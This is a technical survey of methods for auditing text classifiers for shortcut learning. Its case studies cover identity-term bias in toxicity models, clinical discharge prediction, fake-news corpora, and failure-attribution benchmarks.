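The published totals presumably add up all ten training runs, since a sum of about 50 differences between rates can't exceed 50. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. Adding random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms, not from the extra text. AUROC on ordinary comments hardly changed, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed either the problem or the fix.

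This audit relied only on correct labels and cohorts. The researchers already knew which words to suspect, so they did not use highlights, and they would have missed a harmful cue outside their 51 terms.

### Subgroup measures on real comments

Dixon and colleagues also proposed a measure called pinned AUC, which mixes comments about one group with an equal number from the whole dataset. The same team soon replaced it, explaining in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that it fails when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others, which is common in real data.

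The replacements come from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Three of them are AUCs (another name for AUROC) that differ in which comments they compare:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with non-toxic ones that do. A low value warns of false positives.
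- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments that don't mention the group with toxic ones that do. A low value warns of false negatives.

BPSN AUC is the main metric to check for this shortcut because it compares the counterexample cohort, non-toxic comments that mention the group, with toxic comments that don't. Suppose three comments in the cohort score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and three toxic comments about other things score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The toxic comment scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so BPSN AUC is 0.67. If toxic comments about the group all score above 0.8, Subgroup AUC is still 1.

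Borkan and colleagues also defined the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label:

AEG = 1/2 − P(a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment)

It runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is positive when comments about the group get higher scores. Unlike the AUCs, it can detect a shift too small to make harmless comments score higher than toxic ones.

The team released the Civil Comments collection, 1.8 million comments from online forums, to apply the measures to real text. People labelled every comment for toxicity and recorded which identities are mentioned in 450,000 of them. Human labelling catches phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay people, 21% for transgender people, 15% for men and 14% for women.

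The team then compared two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. The later version included the repair by Dixon and colleagues. These are the results on the template sentences, with the equality gap for non-toxic ones:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, before and after | BPSN AUC, before and after | Equality gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.45 |
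| gay | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.57, 0.84 | 0.48, 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.67, 0.98 | 0.47, 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.41, 0.32 |

In the original version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. The repair mostly fixed that ordering, but much of the increase in scores remained. A harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time.

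On the real comments, the repair helped mainly with short ones, for which Jigsaw had added the most text, and changed scores for longer ones little. Scores did not improve for comments about black and Asian people, about whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. These comments serve as an accidental control and strengthen the case that the training data caused the problem.

### Highlights, news articles and a penalty

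Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used an attribution method to show that hate speech classifiers relied too heavily on group names. Their main training set was 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 8.3% of them hateful. They took 25 group names from the highest-weighted words of a logistic regression, then trained BERT and scored its words with a method called Sampling and Occlusion:

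φ(w) = E[ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

Here s is the gap between the raw scores for "hate" and "not hate". The method measures how far s falls when word w is blanked out, and averages this drop over many versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the words around w. A word therefore gets a high score only if it matters in many contexts.

The 20 words with the highest average scores included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mosques" and "homosexuality". They also included "nitrous" and "niro", which have nothing to do with hate speech. Both start with the same letters as the slur at the top of the list, and BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the classifier may have been reacting to a shared piece.

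Hate speech usually names its target, so highlights on group names don't prove that a hate speech classifier is wrong. Kennedy and colleagues therefore collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 names, and assumed that none contained hate speech except in quotations. BERT wrongly flagged 22% of the articles.

They then trained BERT with a penalty on the importance of group names:

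L = L_label + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the group names in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For comparison, they also deleted the names from all training and test texts. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Recall on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
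| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

Deleting the names and applying the strong penalty worked equally well on the news articles, but on Gab deletion lowered F1 by 4.5 points and the penalty by only 1.2. That makes sense if BERT needs the names to recognise some hateful statements but shouldn't treat the names alone as hateful. The weak penalty raised F1 by 1.6 points, which could be chance, since the original model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.1. With posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the problem was smaller to begin with, and the strong penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% while barely changing F1.

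The word "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words after training with the penalty. This is weak evidence of a repair because the training directly lowered the word's importance score. The news articles are better evidence because the penalty never used them, but they can reveal only false positives and are written very differently from Gab posts.

None of these studies had human rationales, which HateXplain later supplied for hate speech.

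### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Among audits of deployed systems, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining all the evidence. During 2024, the team sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In the cohort of statements about Jewish people from one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400, although only 200 were toxic. The researchers also made counterfactual edits, swapping the names of marginalised groups for those of dominant groups. The word "gay" raised toxicity scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised them by 0.05. When the researchers ran SHAP on the errors, 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives were identity terms. The likely source is a correlation between group names and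 hate speech labels. In HateXplain, people had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences that contained the neutral group names used for the swaps.

Comparing cohorts and swapping identity words did not always point to the same cause. Google's service wrongly flagged many comments about Muslims as toxic, but swapping the identity word hardly changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the errors came from related words such as "Islam", which their swaps left in place. An auditor who had only compared cohorts would probably have blamed the identity word.

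Large language models also make these mistakes, but less often. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on harmless comments from three datasets. The model was more likely to flag a comment that contained an offensive term, but around half of its false positives contained none. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave four newer models sentences that were identical except for the group mentioned. Most of the gap in false positives disappeared, though two models still missed more hate speech against women.

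Results on ordinary web text look worse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. Two annotators would have kept 91% of the flagged sentences they read.

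These gaps are harder to interpret than the ones from identical sentences because the researchers compared different sentences for each group. All the sentences had also already triggered at least one filter for harmful text, and the researchers chose the 500 for annotation to include many on which the systems disagreed. Llama Guard also flagged 96% of mentions of Central Americans, but a list of sexual vocabulary caught 99% of the same sentences, so it may have reacted to sexual words rather than nationality.

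*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes a way to repair language models without retraining them. The method keeps a platform's written policy in the prompt and adds short rules learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples. The model checks for exceptions, such as quoted abuse, before it checks for violations, and cites the rule it applied. The researchers can then count how many errors each rule fixes and causes. Across two hate speech datasets and one of contract clauses, this method lowered false positive rates on the affected subgroups by up to 24.1 percentage points.

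In 2017, a single word could make a classifier label a harmless sentence toxic. The best systems now seem less prone to this error. They still flag text that mentions some groups more often, but it has become harder to tell which property of the text is responsible. Classifiers that people train themselves can still learn the old cues from Civil Comments. UNMASK confirmed all ten of its rules on that dataset, though some of them were ordinary insults.

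### Predicting who goes home the next day

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery at one medical centre. In 438 of them (22%), the patient went home the day after surgery. The classifier, BioClinicalBERT (a version of BERT trained on medical text), had to recognise those stays from clinical notes.

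The researchers tried to keep out notes that would give the answer away. For patients who went home the next day, they used only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they removed notes written on or after the day before discharge. The audit then had three steps:

1. Train the classifier on the filtered notes.
2. Run SHAP on the training notes and average the absolute score of each word. Flag a word if it is among the highest scorers and also on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
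3. Replace the flagged words in the training notes with BERT's mask token, then retrain with the same settings.

The words that contributed most to predictions of next-day discharge included "discharge", "dc" and expressions of time that suggested the patient would soon leave. Filtering by date had not removed them. The researchers' example removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled".

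They left the test notes unmasked and compared the two classifiers:

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 61% | 66% |
| Recall | 68% | 57% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Cho and colleagues do not report accuracy, but if the test set has the same class balance as the whole dataset, their precision and recall imply about 83% before retraining and 84% after. Always predicting a longer stay would be 78% accurate. Per 1,000 stays, retraining would reduce false alarms from about 97 to 66, but it would also reduce the number of next-day discharges found from 152 to 128, out of 224.

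The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always predicting 22% would score 0.17. The score depends on both how well a classifier ranks patients and how realistic its probabilities are. Since the ranking got slightly worse while the Brier score improved, the probabilities probably became more realistic.

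It is less clear that the classifier stopped using the discharge words. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random words as a control, so they cannot rule out that masking any words would have made the classifier more cautious. They also warn that the mask token could become a cue. If the flagged words were more common in notes before next-day discharges, the masks that replaced them were too. A classifier that learned to associate masks with discharge would find fewer discharges in the test notes, which contain no masks. That could explain some of the fall in recall. Deleting the flagged words from the test notes, with random words as a control, would have been a more direct test.

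The differences may also be partly due to chance. The paper gives neither the size of the test set nor any confidence intervals. If the researchers held out a fifth of the stays for testing, the fall in recall comes from about ten patients.

### Whether "home tomorrow" is a shortcut

The phrase would count as leaked information if someone wrote it after the hospital needs the prediction. Cho and colleagues filtered the notes by date to prevent this, but staff sometimes complete notes late. An auditor should check when each note was saved as well as the date at the top.

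If the note already existed, the answer depends on what the hospital wants to predict. For a manager who needs to know how many beds will be free, "home tomorrow" is useful evidence that masking would remove. The phrase passes the test that Wang and Culotta used for "spielberg", because adding it to an otherwise neutral note gives a good reason to expect a discharge.

A surgeon who wants help deciding whether a patient is fit to leave has a different task. The phrase records a decision that a colleague has already made, so a classifier that relies on it repeats the staff's opinion as if it were a second one. For the surgeon, the phrase is a shortcut, even if the prediction is nearly always right. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked language may be legitimate planning and that their method can't separate it from leakage. Readers can't resolve this from the results table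 either, because a fall in recall is a loss for the bed manager and possibly an improvement for the surgeon.

The prepared list also limits the audit. A word is flagged only if it has a high SHAP score and is on the list, so the audit can't flag words the researchers didn't think of. For example, "likely home POD1" means the same as "home tomorrow" (POD1 is the first day after the operation). Other notes might mention that a relative is coming with the car, or follow a template that one surgeon uses for simple operations. SHAP might rank these words highly, but the audit would ignore them because they aren't on the list.

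The list can also remove words used in a different sense. In clinical notes, "dc" can mean "discontinue", "discharge" can be fluid from a wound, and "home" often refers to the medicines a patient normally takes. A clinician could read the 200 highest-scoring words in context in an afternoon and would catch both kinds of mistake.

The hospital may not have needed the notes, since a model that used only structured records, such as procedure codes and patients' demographic details, reached an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042. However, hospitals sometimes finalise procedure codes after an operation, so an auditor should check those for leaks as well.

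### What each audit was missing

Cohorts revealed the problem with identity terms. Harmless sentences that mentioned gay people got high toxicity scores, and templates with known labels showed that the word "gay" was responsible. Highlights came later and were most useful for extending the list of suspicious words and designing the penalty. Human rationales were missing for years, though they would have helped to distinguish group names used in an attack from those merely mentioned.

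The hospital audit used highlights to expose the spurious correlation, but did not follow up with cohorts or human rationales. It used a list of discharge terms instead of a clinician's judgement about each note. It also did not separately test longer-stay patients whose notes say "home tomorrow". If 3% of the 1,518 longer stays had such a note, this cohort would contain about 46 stays. Before masking, the classifier wrongly predicted discharge for roughly 13% of all longer stays. If it did so for half of those 46, the Wilson interval for the error rate would run from 36% to 64%, well above 13%, which would be strong evidence that the phrase misleads the classifier.

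The date filter may have made this comparison impossible. Staff are most likely to write "home tomorrow" on the day before a patient leaves, and for longer stays the researchers removed the notes from that day.

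## Shortcuts spread across style, topic or meaning

The audits of toxic comments and hospital notes both relied on lists of suspicious words. These lists miss other features a classifier can rely on, such as a formal tone, the topic or length of a text, or the number of words two sentences share. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* sorts text shortcuts into three classes: occurrence (certain words appear), style (the register or an author's manner, such as Shakespeare's) and concept (the text discusses a particular subject, such as a beer's aroma). Highlighting words works well for occurrence shortcuts but poorly for style and concept shortcuts.

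### Why word highlights miss them

An attribution method divides the credit for a prediction among words, so a cue made of many weak words gets many small scores. Suppose a logistic regression predicts whether a news article is real. An article contains 40 words typical of a news agency, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and the word "hoax", with a coefficient of −2. The logit is 40 × 0.1 − 2 = 2, a probability of 0.88. The score for "hoax" is 20 times the size of any other. A five-word highlight has room for only four of the 40 style words, chosen arbitrarily because their scores are tied. Deleting one style word lowers the probability only to 0.87, but deleting all 40 lowers it to 0.12. The highlight is faithful, but it would not show an auditor that style decided the prediction.

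Length is even harder to detect, because no word represents it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call word overlap an abstract artifact, as opposed to a granular one such as a single word. In the HANS test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so a method that worked perfectly would highlight everything and the auditor would see no pattern.

To address this, the researchers also examine the training data. Training-feature attribution finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the words responsible for that influence. One test pair was "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". An influential training example paired "The red oak tree" with "Red oak yeah", where the repetition is easy to spot. On the researchers' measure of how often a method revealed the overlap, a random baseline scored 16.7, influential training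 examples without highlights scored 32.0, and methods that combined examples with highlights scored between 37.9 and 80.9. Choosing training examples by their similarity to the test pair gave the best results. A person still has to notice the pattern, and the method needs test examples on which the shortcut fails.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures reliance on word overlap instead of depending on a person to notice it. For each test pair, it plots every training example's influence against the word overlap between that example's two sentences, then fits a curve. A U shape means that the most influential examples, whether they supported or opposed the prediction, have the most overlap. The curves had this shape for HANS pairs, even when the model correctly predicted that the first sentence did not entail the second.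 The model relied less on overlap for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, so a test set built to expose a shortcut can exaggerate how much a classifier uses it on everyday text.

An auditor who can write the property as a rule, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for word overlap, does not need highlights, because sorting texts into cohorts by a rule is as easy as sorting by a word.

### Concepts without a fixed vocabulary

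A topic such as food is harder to capture in a rule, because people can mention it in thousands of ways. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier trained on reviews that are mostly favourable when they mention food. It predicts that "The Thai steak is overdressed and underwhelming" is a favourable review, although "Thai steak" never occurred in training. They suggest that this happens because language models represent related words in similar ways.

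The researchers asked ChatGPT which reviews discuss each concept. On a set that people had already labelled, it was right 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% agreement among the human annotators. They then measured bias with the same four cohorts as the cue-by-label grid:

bias = Δ_favourable − Δ_unfavourable

Δ is the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept minus the accuracy on reviews with the same label that don't. In the earlier Spielberg example, Δ is 5.5 points for favourable reviews and −27 points for unfavourable ones, so the bias is 32.5 points.

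For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on ordinary IMDB reviews, the bias for music was 12.1 points. Accuracy on reviews with and without music differed by less than 3 points, because the gains on one label offset the losses on the other. In a set of restaurant reviews, the bias for food was only −0.7. Training without the unfavourable reviews that mentioned food raised it to 14.9, but the same treatment lowered the bias for music to 8.3.

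To test whether a few words were responsible, Zhou and colleagues masked the ten words most associated with each concept and retrained. Across eight concepts, the average size of the bias fell only from 4.9 to 4.4, and for two of them the bias grew. Adding reviews written by ChatGPT to balance the labels lowered the average to 2.7. Masking more words might still work, since ten is a short list for a subject like food. Part of the bias may also have other causes. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on these reviews and was given only eight balanced examples in its prompt, still had a bias of 6.4 for music.

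### Which of two properties a classifier follows

If two properties always occur together in the training data, the labels give a classifier no reason to prefer one. Experiments from 2026 measured which one it picks. The researchers chose 37 properties, such as whether a passage is in Spanish, contains source code, sounds emotional or states falsehoods, and tested them in pairs. For language and code, the design looks like this:

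| | Source code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

The training data fill two cells of the grid, and the counterexample cohorts fill the other two. A classifier that learned to recognise Spanish labels Spanish prose X, while one that learned to recognise code labels it Y. The fine-tuned model labelled the counterexamples according to their language.

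The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each pair twice, the second time with the other two cells, which makes 1,326 contests. For each contest they averaged, over the two test cells, the log-odds that the classifier sided with property A rather than B. They then looked for one strength score s per property such that

average log-odds for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Chess ratings work the same way, with one number per player and a prediction based on the difference. When the researchers fitted the scores without a given pair and then predicted its winner, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with probes on a model's internal activations.

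Among the strongest properties were the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Short highlights are least useful for properties like these, which run through the whole text. Deception, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. In one test, a classifier was trained to distinguish emotional lies from unemotional truths, then given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It favored the label that matched the passage's tone over the one that matched its falsehood by 5.6 in log-odds, or about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on lies that share a tone will therefore probably learn to detect the tone instead.

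Adding one of the two missing cells to the training data, with the intended labels, made the classifier handle the other cell correctly in 69% of cases. The classifier consistently failed on the other cell when the shortcut was stronger than the intended property by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most of those failures involved deception or similar behaviour. When the researchers added smaller numbers of counterexamples, the effect depended on their number rather than their share. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers in the right direction but hardly affected probes.

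An auditor could use such scores to decide which of several correlated properties to test first, but would still need to run the tests. The rankings for probes and fine-tuned models agreed only weakly. Some results also depended on how the properties were paired. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Correlations in real data are seldom as perfect as these, and a language model wrote the passages. AI tools carried out most of the experiments under human direction. The authors are about 80% confident in their overall account and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

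### A fake-news corpus that classifiers can solve without the articles

The ISOT corpus contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Studies routinely report scores above 0.98 on it. To find out what those scores measure, Verma kept to simple linear classifiers that read words and word pairs, and varied the data instead. These are the F1 scores of a logistic regression:

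| Input | F1 | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 | Whether the label is recoverable without the article |
| Title and body | 0.9935 | The conventional score |
| Reuters tags and duplicates removed | 0.9814 | The contribution of known leaks |
| 1,000 highest-weight words also deleted | 0.926 | Whether a few words carry the rest |
| Title only, leaks removed | 0.927 | Whether the classifier needs the article's content |
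| 543 training articles, leaks removed | 0.933 | How easily the classifier learns the signal |

The subject field is enough for a perfect score because the real articles have two subject values and the fake ones have six others. The second leak is the agency's name, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The third is duplication, since 19.4% of the articles in an ordinary test set also appear word for word in the training set.

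Once the subject field was gone, removing the other two obvious leaks lowered the score by only 1.2 points, from 0.9935 to 0.9814, so those two explain little of the score. Verma attributes the drop to removing all three leaks, but the classifier that scored 0.9935 already lacked the subject field.

Deleting words shows that the remaining signal is widely spread, but not that it is spurious, since real evidence of falsehood could be spread out too. The deleted words themselves are better evidence of a shortcut. They include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from website picture credits. None of these words bears on whether a story is true, but deleting them alone would have left most of the shortcut in place.

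**New topics.** Verma next trained classifiers on political news and tested them on other subjects, mainly world news. For comparison, Verma also trained classifiers on earlier articles and tested them on later ones. The last column comes from a different corpus, LIAR, whose test set contains 1,267 short statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated.

| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, later articles | F1, new topics | F1, new topics, proportions matched | AUROC, LIAR |
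|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | 0.9905 | 0.977 | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.56 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.992 | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.57 |

The test on new topics also has a smaller share of fake articles, 11.9% compared with 46.1% in the random split. The published figures imply that the linear classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles in this test, up from 0.6%. With roughly 9,700 real articles, that produces about 530 false alarms, against 1,250 fake articles correctly found. If the test had the same number of fake articles but the random split's proportions, it would have only about 1,530 real articles and about 84 false alarms. This adjustment raises F1 from 0.8067 to 0.9427, and the remaining drop from the random split's 0.9905 reflects a real loss of accuracy.

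Verma also reports that average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, and treats the drop as a loss of ranking ability that class proportions can't affect. But average precision, like precision, depends on those proportions. AUROC, which doesn't depend on them, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987. The linear classifier still ranked articles on new topics well, but its threshold no longer suited them.

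Splitting the data by date hardly lowered the scores because publishers kept the same habits throughout the period. A team that chose this split because it seemed realistic would have missed the shortcut.

DistilBERT beat the linear classifier on familiar topics but did far worse on new ones. The validation articles came from the same topics as the training set, so its validation F1 of 0.9995 did not reveal the problem. Five training runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

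Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the corpus has both real and fake articles, so a rule about publishers fits the data as well as a rule about truth. Training favors whichever rule is easier to learn. A more capable model learns the easier rule more precisely, and its performance drops further when that rule stops working.

The errors suggest that topic was at least as important as publisher. Reuters wrote the real articles in both the training and the test set, so a classifier that relied only on the agency's style should still have labelled the real test articles as real. But DistilBERT labelled about 77% of Reuters' world news articles as fake, presumably because all the real training articles were about politics.

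It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the model's capacity, because DistilBERT saw punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear classifiers. Verma argues that this favoured DistilBERT and so can't explain its failure. But punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so it could have given DistilBERT an extra shortcut, which would raise scores on familiar articles and lower them on new ones.

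On LIAR, another corpus, the classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.56 or 0.57, which is close to guessing, and always answering "real" would have been more accurate than any of them. A lack of shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, because every statement contained words the classifiers knew. However, the statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 400, so a classifier with some real ability to judge articles might also fail on LIAR. High scores on ISOT don't carry over to fact-checking short claims, but this test can't separate the effects of source, length and format.

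### Classifiers that see only part of the input

The classifier that saw only the subject field is a partial-input baseline, a model given only a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) used such baselines on benchmarks where a language model, called the judge, reads the log of an AI agent's work and names the step where the agent went wrong.

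One benchmark contains 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. Its creators had inserted one error into each run of 30 steps. Finding the error should require comparing steps. For example, an agent's reasoning may take for granted that it has found a book, when an earlier step reveals that it hasn't. Xu and Gao trained a logistic regression that scores each step separately and picks the highest. It found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8%. Giving the classifier different parts of each step shows where the signal is:

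| What the classifier sees of each step | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| The agent's reasoning | 100% |
| Reasoning and the rest, without recurring phrases | 98.4% |
| Everything except the reasoning | 21.2% |
| Only the length of the reasoning | 28.9% at best |

The words with the largest weights were "already", "can", "keeps", "so" and "now". An auditor who saw "so" highlighted would probably dismiss it as noise, but the partial-input baseline shows that something in the reasoning reveals the errors.

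It is less clear that this signal is spurious. In one run, the agent argues that a CD is much the same as a cellphone, and a careful reader could spot that mistake without seeing any other step. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate such plain mistakes from traces of how the benchmark's creators inserted the errors. A partial-input baseline is good evidence of a spurious correlation only when there is good reason to think the partial input shouldn't be enough to predict the label.

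As with the sentence pairs in MNLI, a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that another model, here the judge, uses it. The same runs contained a second cue, because the agent's reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao moved this cue without moving the error by having a language model write plausible reasoning for the later steps, up to step 30.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had together located 361 errors at the point where the reasoning originally stopped, and none of those answers moved to step 30. The two models' accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned four judges on the benchmark's labels. These judges had scored at least 99.7% before the text was added, then lost between 31 and 99 points. The single-step classifier, whose input doesn't show where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points, so the added text alone doesn't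 explain the larger losses.

Few of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30 either, at most 8.4%. Most of the wrong answers were other steps after the error. An auditor who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have cleared these judges, so audits need to measure accuracy too.

A judge can also match the score of a partial-input baseline without using the same cue. On a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 found 55% of the errors that agents had made naturally, compared with 20% for the classifier. From the totals alone, GPT-4.1 would have seemed no better than word-spotting.

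### Choosing a test for a given dataset

An audit can start with partial-input baselines, which need the least computing time. Verma's whole study of linear classifiers took about 12 minutes on one computer. Each baseline can be trained on, for example, only the metadata, the title, the length of the text, or one sentence of a pair. If a baseline scores well, the auditor can narrow the input one field at a time, as Xu and Gao did, until the score drops sharply.

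The next step is to hold out whole sources or topics. This works best when every source has texts with both labels, because what a classifier has learned about particular sources then doesn't help it label texts from a new one. The auditor should report AUROC as well as F1 with matched class proportions, so that a drop in F1 caused by a badly placed threshold isn't mistaken for evidence of a shortcut.

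In a corpus such as ISOT, where all of a publisher's articles have the same label, no split can fully separate style from truth, so the only solution is new data. Verma suggests collecting both true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by including stories that it later retracted or corrected.

Transfer to another corpus is the broadest test, but its failures are the hardest to interpret. The second corpus should define the labels the same way and contain texts of similar length. Good transfer doesn't prove that a classifier avoids shortcuts, since two corpora can share a shortcut if their creators collected them in similar ways.

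These tests can reveal that a classifier relies on something other than the intended evidence, but they seldom identify what that is. An auditor who suspects a property can label the texts for it with a rule, a language model or the features in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, then compare cohorts as they would for a word. To confirm the suspicion, they need to change the property throughout each text, preferably with the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues devised.

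## Whether auditors find a shortcut nobody suspected

Most of the tests so far check whether a classifier uses a shortcut that someone already suspects, such as the director's name, the web-form line or the length of the text. A method can be good at this and still be useless for discovering a shortcut that nobody has thought of. An auditor can also miss a shortcut that the classifier uses, or raise a false alarm about a cue that it ignores. Measuring both kinds of mistake requires some classifiers with a known shortcut, some without, and auditors who don't know which is which.

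### Planted signals in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this on images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

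To check what each network had learned, they calculated a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the signal's class c, added the signal, and measured how often the prediction changed to c:

spurious score = P(prediction with signal = c | prediction without signal ≠ c)

A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These cut-offs leave out partial shortcuts. For example, the invented classifier that changed its prediction for 60 of 500 unfavourable reviews when an auditor added "Directed by Spielberg." would score 0.12 and fit neither definition.

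The researchers then compared attribution maps, the image equivalent of highlights, in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a shortcut network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a shortcut network and a normal one on images without the signal. High is bad, because an auditor who sees only such images gets no warning.
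- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps on images with the signal. High is bad, because the normal network looks as guilty as the other.

All three use an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The researchers' rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the three tasks. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

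| Signal and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Tag, integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.45–0.68 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.13–0.29 | 0.23–0.38 | 0.36–0.55 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.18–0.30 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.38–0.56 |
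| Blur, integrated gradients | 0.17–0.31 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13–0.35 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.51–0.73 |

The maps marked the tag reasonably well but mostly missed the blur, even though the comparison used images that contained it. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms.

The maps also gave false alarms for networks that did not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps with the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag, and found similarities from 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog pictures, plain gradient maps matched that ideal slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for networks that used the tag (0.71), so an auditor could not have used those maps to tell the two kinds of network apart.

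The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert an auditor who doesn't know the signal. Yet three of the four methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule, so the maps of the two kinds of network did differ. The maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, though, and a difference only helps an auditor who can recognise it as a sign of trouble.

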